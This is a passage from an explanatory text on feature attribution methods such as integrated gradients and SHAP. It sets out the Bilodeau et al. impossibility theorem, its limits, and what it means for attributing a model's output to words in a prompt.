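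Robust training encourages the model to behave differently, because changing both positions by 0.1 can lower $f$ from 1 to 0.8, while the output of a model that treats any value below 0.5 as zero would fall only to 0.9. That model's gradient at $(1, 0)$ is $(1, 0)$, which identifies the correct position. This is probably only part of what happens in a deep network. Robust training also does not help with an existing model, since it produces a different one.

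In the example, gradient × input gives the correct scores of 1 and 0 without any change in training, because the empty position contains exactly zero. In a prompt, an irrelevant word still has a non-zero embedding, and its gradient may be large because the model's output would change if a name replaced it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding may not remove that effect.

### An impossibility theorem

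*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general negative result on IG, SHAP and similar methods. It examines whether a feature's score shows how the output would change if that feature moved a little in either direction. For instance, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher or a lower value of some feature would help.

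The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change in output from the reference. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$. IG and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem also requires that the reference at least sometimes lie outside the small range of values in question, and that the class of possible models be rich enough. A class is rich enough if it contains functions made of a few linear pieces, which ReLU networks can represent exactly.

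One feature is enough to see why the conclusion follows. Let the reference be 0 and the actual input 1. By completeness, the score must equal $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between:

| Behaviour near $x = 1$ | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | IG or SHAP | Gradient | Change in output from $x = 1$ to $1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
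| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.1 |

The first three models have the same score but respond differently to a small increase. The last has a score of zero but responds as strongly as the first. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any score and any behaviour near the input, a rich class of models contains one with both. They construct it by keeping the behaviour near the input fixed and changing the function elsewhere until it has the required score.

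They state the conclusion in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. For every such test,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem shows that satisfying both requirements, as IG and SHAP do, does not make the scores informative about small changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

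The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can distinguish responsive from unresponsive features without error if the change is small enough, while complete and linear methods cannot guarantee better results than guessing. The gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes, as saturation shows.

### What the theorem leaves open

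The guarantee covers the worst model in the class, which training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two answers to this objection. One is a proof for a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the score and the slope have different signs between a quarter and half of the time. For $n = 2$ and references with a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.6, the signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

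How often the score is misleading depends heavily on the reference. The mean of zero matters, although the proposition as stated doesn't require it. With a single reference at 0.775, which has the same mean square, the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time.

The other answer comes from an experiment in which researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. They checked whether attribution scores predicted which direction of movement would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

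So the problem extends beyond artificial functions. But the image results concern single pixels, whose effects are tiny, and none of the models processed text. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, so it can't explain why they failed on images.

The theorem also doesn't cover what would happen if a given word were removed, which is the question people most often ask about a prompt. Removal moves the feature all the way to the reference, and the theorem concerns only changes that stop short of it. In the first three rows of the table, setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 1, as the score predicts. With several features, the prediction can still fail, for example when the same clue appears twice in a prompt, but the cause is then the interaction between features.

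Replacing one word with another is closer to what the theorem covers. An IG score for "Mary" relative to a padding token describes the step from padding to "Mary", but guarantees nothing about the effect of changing "Mary" to "Anne". Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for continuous inputs and say that the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

Their recommendation is to define the question first and then answer it by running the model. They calculate how many runs this takes to find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature, if its slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ random values in a range of width $\delta$, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

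$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a random sample of one feature hits the sensitive region with probability 0.4, so five runs detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. If ten features can change together, the probability falls to about $0.4^{10}$, or 0.0001, and detecting the effect takes an estimated 20,000 runs.

A search of this kind is infeasible for the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small embedding. But questions about words rarely require one, because usually only a few replacements are of interest. One can test whether the model would still answer correctly with "Anne" in place of "Mary" by making the replacement and running the model once.
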